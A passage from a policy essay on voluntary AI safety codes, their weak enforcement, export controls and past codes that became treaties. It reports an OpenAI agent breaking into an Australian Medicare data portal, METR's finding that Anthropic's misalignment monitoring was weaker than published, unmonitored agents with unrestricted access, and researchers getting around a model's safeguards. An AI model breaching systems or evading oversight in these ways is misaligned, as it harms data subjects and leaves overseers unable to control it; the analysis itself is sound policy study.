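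Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023. Frequent revision can be reasonable, since the tests and the models keep changing, and all twelve frameworks provide for updates. But because the Seoul text leaves the thresholds to each company, a company can also loosen its commitment without breaking that text.

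The theory of repeated games also suggests that companies would break a promise to pause unilaterally before they broke their other promises. A pledge to pause only if rivals do is easier to keep, but no developer will stop if each waits for the others to stop first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on condition that the other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

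### What an outside reviewer adds

Anthropic has gone further than the codes require by publishing long reports on the risks of its own models and letting METR review parts of them. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. Anthropic gave the reviewers unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the public text, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the planned changes.

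The next report, of August 2026, ran to 186 pages and dealt with three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In places it disclosed problems that few companies would report in a questionnaire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out topics including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

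METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

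The review also drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers could not have learned this from public documents. The OECD's new form has a box for developers to tick if they monitor their systems after release, and Anthropic could tick it truthfully whether its monitoring was strong or weak.

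Outside access thus changed the assessment, even though METR and Anthropic agreed on the main conclusion. An outsider who saw only that conclusion would have trusted the safeguards, and might have kept trusting them when the next, more capable model arrived. But none of the codes required Anthropic to give METR access. Anthropic could end the arrangement, and a company with worse monitoring has more reason never to start one. Reviewers may also have ties to the companies they review, so the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their evaluators' financial and governance ties.

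### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government only heard about it in September. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

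The Hiroshima code asks developers to share information about incidents with public authorities, among others, and OpenAI supports the code and files reports under it. For two to four months, the government could not close the hole, check what else had come through it or warn anyone whose records were at risk. Yet it would be difficult to show that OpenAI broke the code, because the code sets no deadline and does not say which authority a developer must tell. California's law on frontier AI, by comparison, gives developers 15 days to report the critical incidents it covers.

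OpenAI's monitoring was at fault if the company did not notice the breach until shortly before it told the Australian government, but if it knew in June, the fault was in its reporting. The code does not help in either case, because it neither defines an incident nor sets a deadline for reporting one after a company discovers it.

In a Future of Life Institute survey that spring, OpenAI had already said that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents, according to the institute's index. It did publish nine reports on malicious use of its models between February 2024 and February 2026, describing how it had caught spies, fraudsters and propagandists. Such reports make a company look vigilant. It has less to gain from describing what its own AI agents did, though OpenAI did disclose the attack on Hugging Face in July. The two incidents that summer reached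 the public or the victim on quite different schedules.

Companies also share information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had done so, without naming the firms or the kinds of incident. This sharing may help a competitor fix the same flaw, but it does not help a foreign health service.

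Australia eventually found out about this breach, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often breaches happen. Nobody outside the companies can say how many others have gone unreported.

### Did signing change anything?

In the White House study, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. The two-month head start explains little of this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the way the early signatories did business, so their higher average may not mean that they took the promises more seriously.

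The White House scores can't show whether signing changed what companies did, because they were measured only once, after the companies had signed. Suppose ten careful companies already do eight of the ten things in a code, and ten careless ones do four. If the careful ones sign and nobody changes anything, signatories score eight and the others four. The scores would be the same if all twenty had started at four and signing had moved ten of them up to eight. The White House scores also include no non-signatories for comparison, because all 16 companies had signed.

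The Seoul frameworks allow a rough before-and-after comparison. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by December 2025 there were twelve. The summit can't have prompted the earliest, which Anthropic published eight months beforehand. A deadline that drew international press attention is a plausible cause of several later ones, but the EU and California were also preparing rules that call for similar documents. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to those legal deadlines. The summit probably hastened publication, but the published frameworks can't show whether any company tested a model longer or held one back because of what it had signed.

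Several participants told the OECD that writing their Hiroshima reports had clarified who was responsible for what and got their technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. This is a modest change in behaviour, but the testimony is limited and comes from organizations that had volunteered and had no reason to call the exercise useless.

It is just as hard to tell how the Seoul commitments affected companies' pledges to pause. Four signatories weakened their pledges, so the commitments did not prevent a retreat. But the companies might have dropped the pledges sooner, or more completely, if they had never signed.

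Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, about six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it, so that readers can judge what the companies would have done anyway. A company's own word about this would be weak evidence. Stronger evidence would come from its test schedules, security budgets and release dates from before and after it signed, which an outside reviewer with the kind of access METR had could ask to see.

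## Enforcing a code against rogue actors

The Australian government could complain after the Medicare breach, but the Hiroshima code contained no penalty for it to apply. Governments that want to enforce a code have to use powers they already have, such as control over what they buy, what their companies may sell, and who may enter their markets. Which of these they can use depends on whether the offender signed the code and broke it, refused to sign, or is a criminal group that nobody would ask to sign.

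### Signatories that break their word

The mildest penalty is a public finding that a company or state has broken a specific promise. Journalists and campaigners can accuse a company, but the present codes are worded so loosely that it can often correctly reply that they allowed what it did. A finding is harder to dismiss if the signatories agreed beforehand which body would make it, gave that body access to the evidence and let the accused reply. None of the international codes provides for this. The closest equivalent is the OECD's power to remove an organization from its website.

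The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that several technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes further. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company will set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits and enforce fixes. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor with inside access could find breaches that outsiders would miss, but the company hires the auditor and its own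 board decides what to do about the findings.

Suspending a member penalizes it only if membership has benefits. A company suspended from the Hiroshima reporting scheme would lose only a logo on a website. A better-designed code might give members early warnings about vulnerabilities, and the threat of losing those would be a stronger deterrent. But withholding the warnings would make a careless developer more dangerous, so the other members would do better to suspend its vote or its commercial privileges.

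Governments are also large customers, and they could agree to buy AI only from companies in good standing. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from signatory governments and would gain $500 million by skipping two months of outside tests. If being found in breach would cost it a year's contracts, a 20% chance of being caught makes its expected loss $400 million, and it skips the tests. At 30%, the expected loss is $600 million, and it completes them. Like other penalties, the loss of contracts deters a breach only if detection is likely enough.

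The United States used this power in 2026, but to penalise a company for insisting on a restriction. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict how the government could use its models, and the two sides went to court. Any developer thinking of binding itself to a strict code has to consider that its largest customer may object.

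### When a refuser decides to join

A state or company that never signed the code can't be threatened with expulsion. Members can still penalize refusal through conditional access, which means supplying chips, cloud services or models, or opening their markets, only to those who accept the rules. Withholding chips mainly hurts states and companies that want to train models. Cloud providers can cut off a customer overnight because they rent out computing power, whereas a chip keeps working after it is sold. Withholding models hurts people who use AI without building it, and closing a market hurts developers that need foreign customers.

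Suppose a state gains G by refusing, perhaps because its developers avoid expensive tests. It would lose L if the members cut it off completely and it found no substitute. The members carry out the cut-off with probability p, and the state can replace a share s of the loss from elsewhere. Its expected loss is p(1 − s)L, so it joins when

p(1 − s)L > G.

With invented values of L = 10, G = 3 and p = 0.9, a state that can replace only a tenth of what it loses (s = 0.1) expects to lose 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 by refusing. That is more than its gain of 3, so it joins. If it can replace 70%, it expects to lose only 2.7, so it refuses. The state switches from joining to refusing at s = 1 − G/(pL), or about 0.67. Above that level, greater resolve to cut the state off is of little use, because at s = 0.7 even a certain cut-off costs the state 3, the same as its gain.

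The condition takes for granted that members keep their access. If a state that follows every rule may still lose access with probability r, joining reduces its risk only from p to r, and the condition becomes

(p − r)(1 − s)L > G.

The left-hand side, with the same L and p, comes to this:

| Share the state can replace (s) | Members are never cut off (r = 0) | Members face a 50% risk (r = 0.5) |
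|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1: joins | 3.6: joins |
| 0.4 | 5.4: joins | 2.4: refuses |
| 0.7 | 2.7: refuses | 1.2: refuses |

A supplier that cuts off its friends unpredictably thus weakens its threat. It also gives them a reason to build substitutes, which raises s for the next dispute. And p is rarely as high as 0.9, because the supplier's own companies lose sales in a cut-off, and a refuser may reasonably expect those companies to lobby against it.

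### How much a refuser can replace

The value of s varies across uses of AI, and it is still low for training frontier models. China, the main alternative to American supply, has only about 15% of the compute in the largest AI supercomputers. The Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than its American rival Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. A third country that lost access to Nvidia's chips would have to compete with Chinese developers for Huawei's.

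Running a finished model takes less computing power, so s is higher there, and open-weight models raise it much further for states that only want to use AI. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek worked under American chip restrictions and claimed that R1 rivaled leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. Countries without suitable chips for training can download smaller open-weight models and adapt them on ordinary servers. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A bank that wants to answer customers' questions can accept that delay, and its s may be 0.9 or more. For an agency that defends power stations against hackers with the newest tools, a few months could matter a great deal.

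Smuggling adds a little to the supply of chips available to rogue actors. Gomes cites a network that the US Department of Justice broke up after it had used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, while the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands.

Gomes's main worry is that users who lose access to auditable AI services will move to private machines, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, which nobody can audit. More of them would stay on auditable services if the supplier offered a supervised alternative, such as subsidised time on a monitored cloud. This is a reason to make the conditional offer generous as well as to make the threat credible.

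### The banks' blacklist

Banking offers the best evidence that a small group of countries can change the laws of countries outside it. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, with 16 members, to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. Its recommendations are soft law. According to Zerden (2022), *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of the political scientist Julia Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, FATF is based in Paris, has 39 members and a staff of 65, and reaches over 200 economies through nine regional groups. Its experts review each country's laws and how they are enforced. Countries that fall short may go on a "grey list" and promise reforms. Iran and North Korea are almost permanently on the blacklist.

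FATF has no power to fine anyone, and for most listed countries it doesn't ask banks to withdraw. Morse argues that banks withdraw anyway. Foreign banks examine transactions with the listed country more closely and charge more for them. The country's own banks then press their government to change the law, as Morse found in Thailand and the Philippines. The government can't negotiate an end to this pressure, because FATF never ordered it. Morse also counted at least 18 official US allies that had been on the grey list, which makes it hard to dismiss the list as an American weapon.

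Economists and political scientists disagree about how much a listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) hurts a country financially. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-examined the models behind the claim that investors flee listed countries and doubted the claim. Later tests with fuller data found no statistically significant link between listing and four kinds of financial flow, including cross-border bank liabilities and foreign direct investment. Banks consult dozens of competing lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from the listing of a whole country.

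If the sceptics are right, governments have rewritten their laws to avoid a loss that mostly doesn't happen. The joining condition depends on the L a government expects, so the belief that L is large can sustain a regime for decades even if it is wrong, though a government that refused to comply might find that it lost little. It is also unclear what the new laws achieved, since Morse did not examine whether money laundering or terrorist financing declined.

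For AI, cloud companies, insurers and investors could play the role that banks play for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). If a respected body listed the countries that let developers release frontier models untested, an insurer might charge more to cover a data centre in one of them. But a country can download a substitute for many AI models, whereas it has no good substitute for the international banking system. The AI codes also still lack a published standard like FATF's 40 recommendations, which it issued in 1990, ten years before it first listed countries that fell short.

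### Access to American models

In June 2026, the United States cut off access to two AI models, though it did not connect the measure to any code. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and barred foreigners from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

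Anthropic thought the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. A foreign user who lost access to Fable could therefore replace nearly all of its ability at that one task, so s was close to 1. The value of s would have been much lower for the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

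The government restored access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions were on the list, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), and everyone else still needed a licence. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

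The "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 leaders discussed at Évian that month would have offered a way around these restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the partners could be countries or companies, and would use American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Such a scheme could reward good conduct under a code by admitting governments that require tests of frontier models and protect their weights. No such condition appears in the published accounts. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help to set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

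The administration built its own programme instead. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed the administration's approval for the lists of partners who get their most advanced cybersecurity models first. The White House calls this voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers it de facto licensing. Because the administration has not published the framework behind the programme, it is unclear which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). A state would also struggle to meet conditions it cannot read. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that companies were eager to become trusted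 partners but confused about who was one.

Britain's experience in September shows the programme's priorities most clearly. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. That is a real security reason, but the request delayed safety testing by an ally with long experience of it. The administration dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

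### Safety rules or national advantage?

Export controls that served a safety code would depend on how the recipient behaves, and any state could read the conditions in advance. The June order only partly met that standard. The government identified a fault, the company fixed it and access returned, which is roughly how a safety rule should work. But the order based access on nationality, so under its terms a Canadian safety researcher lost access while an American with no interest in safety kept it.

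Controls on chips have worked in a similar way. President Biden's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). China and others in the third group could buy nothing under the rule, while countries in the middle group could earn better terms, though never the best ones, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. This came close to conditional access, but the conditions mainly concerned keeping chips and model weights from rivals, and a country could have met them without testing any models for danger. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect.

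China also controls technology exports. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including systems that recommend content to individual users. The Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, which depends on such a system. The change gave Beijing a say in the sale and had little to do with whether a buyer would use the technology safely.

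Washington and Beijing are mostly pursuing national security and commercial advantage, with some concern for safety. Neither gives a country better access to advanced chips or new frontier models for joining a code. They could add that condition fairly easily, since they already have the licensing offices and the lists. If both set the same condition, a country that refused it would have almost nowhere else to get those chips or models, and most states would probably join. But as long as the two compete for customers, a country turned away by one can go to the other.

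The American cut-off has already left some foreign governments doubting that they can depend on the United States, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries with public money in about 135 projects to build their own AI. Many of these projects began before June and will never rival the leading models. But Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, recalls that distrust of American technology outlasted the reforms that followed. In the joining condition, the episode raised r immediately and will probably raise s over the following years.

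### Criminals and terrorists

A terrorist group has no contracts, votes or export licences to lose, so a code can affect it only through duties that states impose on people within their borders and then enforce.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo the training. Gomes cites experiments in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a commercial model's safeguards. A group that wanted to make a pathogen could remove an open-weight model's safeguards in the same way and run it privately. The group would still need materials and probably rented computing power. A state can require cloud companies to identify their large customers and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, and it can prosecute companies that don't comply. But if one country doesn't impose or enforce these rules, the group can order from companies there.

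The UN Security Council addressed the same problem for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, and to control the relevant materials and exports. It binds all UN members, including those that never signed a weapons treaty. A committee collects reports from states and matches those that need help with those that offer it, but it does not investigate or prosecute violations.

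More than 180 of the 193 members have filed at least one report, and many have passed new laws. This is rather weak evidence that the laws prevent attacks, because states report on themselves, controls on biological materials remain patchy, and nobody knows how many attacks the laws have stopped. Some governments also objected in 2004 that fifteen countries were legislating for the whole world. An AI version could require all states to criminalise the use of AI to build such weapons and to make cloud companies check their customers. It would avoid the slow process of collecting signatures, but it would need the consent of all five permanent members, including the United States and China.

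The Proliferation Security Initiative is very close in form to a code of conduct, with no treaty and no secretariat. President George W. Bush launched it in May 2003, after Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen in December 2002 and had to let it go because no law forbade the delivery. Eleven countries drew up the initiative's principles, and over 100 now support them. These countries promise to stop and search suspect cargoes where national and international law already allow it. The US added binding agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many ships are registered, which make it quicker to get permission to board.

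Officials disagree about whether the Proliferation Security Initiative deserves credit for its best-known success. In October 2003, Germany and Italy diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. Libya gave up the programme two months later, and American officials credited the initiative. But John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state at the time, later said the operation was part of a separate effort. In 2006 another official, Robert Joseph, claimed about two dozen successful cases of cooperation within a year but gave few details. The US Government Accountability Office complained in 2008 that agencies had no adequate way to measure results. The initiative probably made interceptions easier to arrange through joint exercises and personal contacts, but the public record can't show how many would have happened anyway.

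Governments could copy this arrangement for smuggled AI chips, which are shipped through ports. It wouldn't help with model weights, because a thief can send those over the internet within hours.

### Sanctions and sabotage

Sanctions go beyond conditional access by withholding things unrelated to AI, such as bank accounts, oil or airline parts. This raises L, but also the cost to the countries imposing them. Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged 34% of 204 episodes at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five, finding that in many of the others force had decided the matter or the target had never conceded. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeed more often when the demands are modest. They might therefore persuade a small state to prosecute chip smugglers,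 but are much less likely to persuade a government to give up a technology that it thinks will decide its future.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider the case in which nothing else has worked. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival build AI that could dominate it. Because each side knows this, each should hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

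The threats would rise in steps. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was doing, then corrupt a training run through a covert cyberattack, then openly attack power supplies or data centres, and in the extreme case fire missiles at them. To keep this stable, governments would, under the proposal, make the steps known in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside.

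Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. AI improves gradually, and a software breakthrough may be invisible to satellites, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Defenders reply that spies can watch very large projects, which involve thousands of people and enormous amounts of electricity, and that governments could name a specific trigger, such as AI systems that do AI research without human help. But large projects are becoming harder to watch as AI does more of the work and companies spread training over several sites, and governments would have to agree on how to recognize the trigger from outside.

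A more serious objection is that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that a state facing permanent domination might attack anyway, so it is safer to discuss limits beforehand. This is persuasive only if leaders would see a rival's project as a threat of permanent domination. If they wouldn't, talk of sabotage could create the fear it is supposed to manage, and lead each side to hide and harden its data centres. Sabotage would also only delay a project, since the target can rebuild. The proposal's supporters accept this and would use the delay to negotiate.

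Even if the threat of sabotage worked, it would be a poor way to enforce a code. Nobody would bomb a data centre because its owner had failed to report an incident or skipped a month of testing. Sabotage could at most deter a bid for dominance, and only a few states could carry it out. The ordinary promises in the codes would still need milder penalties.

### When the refuser is a leading power

No group of states can currently force the United States or China to follow an AI code. The United States has about three-quarters of the compute in the largest AI supercomputers and can replace most of what others might withhold. Its allies control a few things it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American military protection, so they almost certainly would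 not carry out a threat to cut off the United States.

China's case is different, because the United States already withholds its best chips and models. If China would face much the same restrictions whether or not it joined a code, then r is about equal to p, and the left-hand side of the joining condition is about zero whatever L and s are. The American framework for reviewing models before release doesn't give Washington leverage over China either. It relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and "China doesn't care about that."

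Other regimes have also made exceptions for powerful states. FATF suspended Russia's membership a year after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist the country, although Ukraine asked it to. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution that would bind them.

The remaining members can still enforce the code among themselves and against smaller countries that refuse to join. They can also press a leading power's companies, which want foreign customers even if their government rejects the code. Several American developers signed the Paris Call when the US government had not. But any promise that slows members down puts them at a greater disadvantage if the strongest developer is free to ignore it. A leading power will accept such a promise only when it fears an accident or its rival's next model more than it values its freedom to act. It will then expect the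 rival to accept the same limit and let someone verify compliance.

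## How voluntary codes become binding rules

The G7 presented the Hiroshima code as guidance for developers to follow until governments worked out firmer rules. Supporters of AI codes often expect them to harden over time, meaning that voluntary rules become legally binding. A few codes on other subjects have become treaties, one of them within two years, but others have stayed voluntary for more than two decades.

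### Three codes that became treaties

In the early 1980s a company could export a pesticide that its own government had banned, and the importing country might never hear of the ban. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) issued a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides in 1985. According to Hough, the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, inspired the code. In 1989 the FAO and the UN Environment Programme added a procedure called prior informed consent. Governments reported the chemicals they had banned or severely restricted, other governments decided whether to accept further imports, and exporting countries were supposed to make their firms respect those decisions.

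At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments called for a binding version by 2000. Negotiations ran from March 1996 to March 1998, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention that September. The treaty took effect only in 2004, but according to its own official history, governments followed the new procedure voluntarily in the meantime. More than 170 countries named some 265 national authorities to handle the paperwork. Most governments had practised the procedure for years before it became binding, though it is unknown how many dangerous shipments they stopped in that time.

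Nuclear accident reporting became binding much faster, because the voluntary guidelines failed publicly. In May 1984 experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, drew up advice for neighbouring states on which accidents to report, to whom and in what detail. The IAEA published it in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose it.

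According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the IAEA's board asked on 21 May for two treaties, one on early notification and one on emergency help, that would take the existing guidelines into account. Experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Fifty countries signed at once, the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported, and the notification treaty took effect a month later.

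Under the guidelines, states should report an accident if radioactive material might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The test in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is almost the same, and the list of facts a state must supply follows the guidelines nearly item by item. The treaty changed "should" to "shall". The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when asked what the treaty would have changed in April. The treaty also let states take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though any state could opt out of this.

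The difference may be smaller than Blix implied. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would leave the country. Under the treaty, the state where an accident happens still makes that judgment, so a government could give the same excuse today. Delegates also set aside a Dutch proposal to require reports of every accident that needed an emergency response outside the plant. The treaty now has 136 parties, including four international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

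The treaty against bribery resulted from years of American pressure. The United States had banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and for 20 years American executives complained about rivals whose governments allowed bribes or made them tax-deductible. Three administrations pressed other rich countries to change their laws. The Los Angeles Times' *29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery* called this a "bruising diplomatic campaign". At American urging, the OECD adopted a recommendation against foreign bribery in 1994 and another against the tax deductions in 1996. In May 1997 its ministers approved a revised text with an annex of "agreed common elements" for national criminal laws. Negotiators based the treaty on the annex and finished it in three rounds, by November.

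The voluntary texts seem to have changed little by themselves. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1998) cites testimony that alleged bribery by foreign firms had affected contracts worth almost $30 billion over the previous year. Criminal law in the firms' home countries still did not forbid such bribery. Under the treaty, governments had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). But sixteen of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind, so a binding rule does not guarantee enforcement.

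The bribery treaty was also designed to take effect once five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, provided that those five accounted for 60% of the ten's exports. No big exporter therefore had to restrict its own firms long before its main competitors did. If this condition had not been met by the end of 1998, any two willing countries could start without the rest. Commercial interest was not the only motive, though. Abbott and Snidal (2002), in *Values and Interests*, argue that explaining this kind of law requires considering people's moral aims together with their interests.

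### Three that stayed voluntary or failed

The Hague Code of Conduct covers ballistic missiles. Its members send one another annual declarations of their missile policies and notice before they launch a missile or space rocket, but they don't make this information public. The code doesn't limit how many missiles they can own. It started with 93 states in 2002 and had 145 by 2026. Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*, report that only about a third of members filed declarations in 2005. The share passed two-thirds a few years later, after members introduced a simplified form for countries with nothing to declare. Maitre and Meyzonnade rate the record of members with missiles or space launchers as perfectly satisfactory, although they write for a project whose purpose is to promote the code.

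China, Pakistan and Iran have stayed out of the code. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, and the US State Department complained that it had given only a few hours' notice. The United States and 40 other governments then called for at least 24 hours' notice. According to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and considered China bound by neither the code nor its own past notifications. Even members would struggle to say what counts as late, because the code sets no clear deadline and doesn't firmly define the launches it covers.

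The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles has broad support. The Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCOC Newsletter* (2026) notes that 172 countries voted for a UN resolution on it in 2024. But the 41 governments asked only for wider participation in notification arrangements, not for a missile treaty. The United States and Russia have had their own agreement on launch notices since 1988, so two of the states with the most at stake already get the notices they need from each other.

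The IAEA's code on radioactive sources has an even larger following. Hospitals and factories use these sources to treat cancer or sterilise equipment, and a lost or stolen one can kill. The agency's board approved the code in September 2003, and by August 2025, 153 states had written to the director general to support it, according to the IAEA. Every three years, national experts meet to report on progress and compare problems. On the code's twentieth anniversary, the director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of "steady progress" and asked for more political commitment (IAEA, 2023). An agency's view of its own code is weak evidence of what the code achieved, but the regular meetings at least give states a reason to make progress they can report.

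It is less clear why no treaty on radioactive sources followed. Four people died in Goiânia, Brazil, after scrap collectors opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine in 1987. But the damage from such accidents usually stays within one country, so neighbours have less reason to demand a binding rule than they had after Chernobyl.

The EU's space code was never adopted. The European Union proposed it in September 2007, had a first draft by the end of 2008, and spent years consulting other spacefaring countries. In July 2015, delegates from 109 states came to New York for what the EU had billed as negotiations, according to the chair's summary, *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (Marchisio, 2015). Russia and China led the opposition and won over Brazil, India, South Africa and the Non-Aligned Movement (*Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New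 York*, Arms Control Wonk, 2015).

The objections that defeated the EU's draft space code were largely about procedure. Several states disliked how the EU had drafted it and consulted others, and the EU had no formal UN mandate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Code of conduct* (2025). The EU conceded that any further talks needed a mandate from the General Assembly. But no UN forum was ideal. The Arms Control Association's *No End in Sight for Space Code* reports the chair's concern that the Conference on Disarmament, for example, restricts its membership and makes little progress. The episode should worry supporters of AI codes, since the G7 also wrote its code first and invited the rest of the world afterwards.

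### What the treaties had in common

People who hope for hardening usually point to an accident, a powerful sponsor, companies that want their rivals bound, or a text precise enough to copy into law. The six cases compare roughly like this:

| Code | Treaty? | Accident | Sponsor of a binding rule | Firms wanting rivals bound | Text ready to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, 1989 | After 9 years | Bhopal, before the code | UN agencies, the Rio summit | Not evident | Yes, a working procedure |
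| Nuclear accidents, 1985 | After 20 months | Chernobyl | Most nuclear states | Not evident | Yes |
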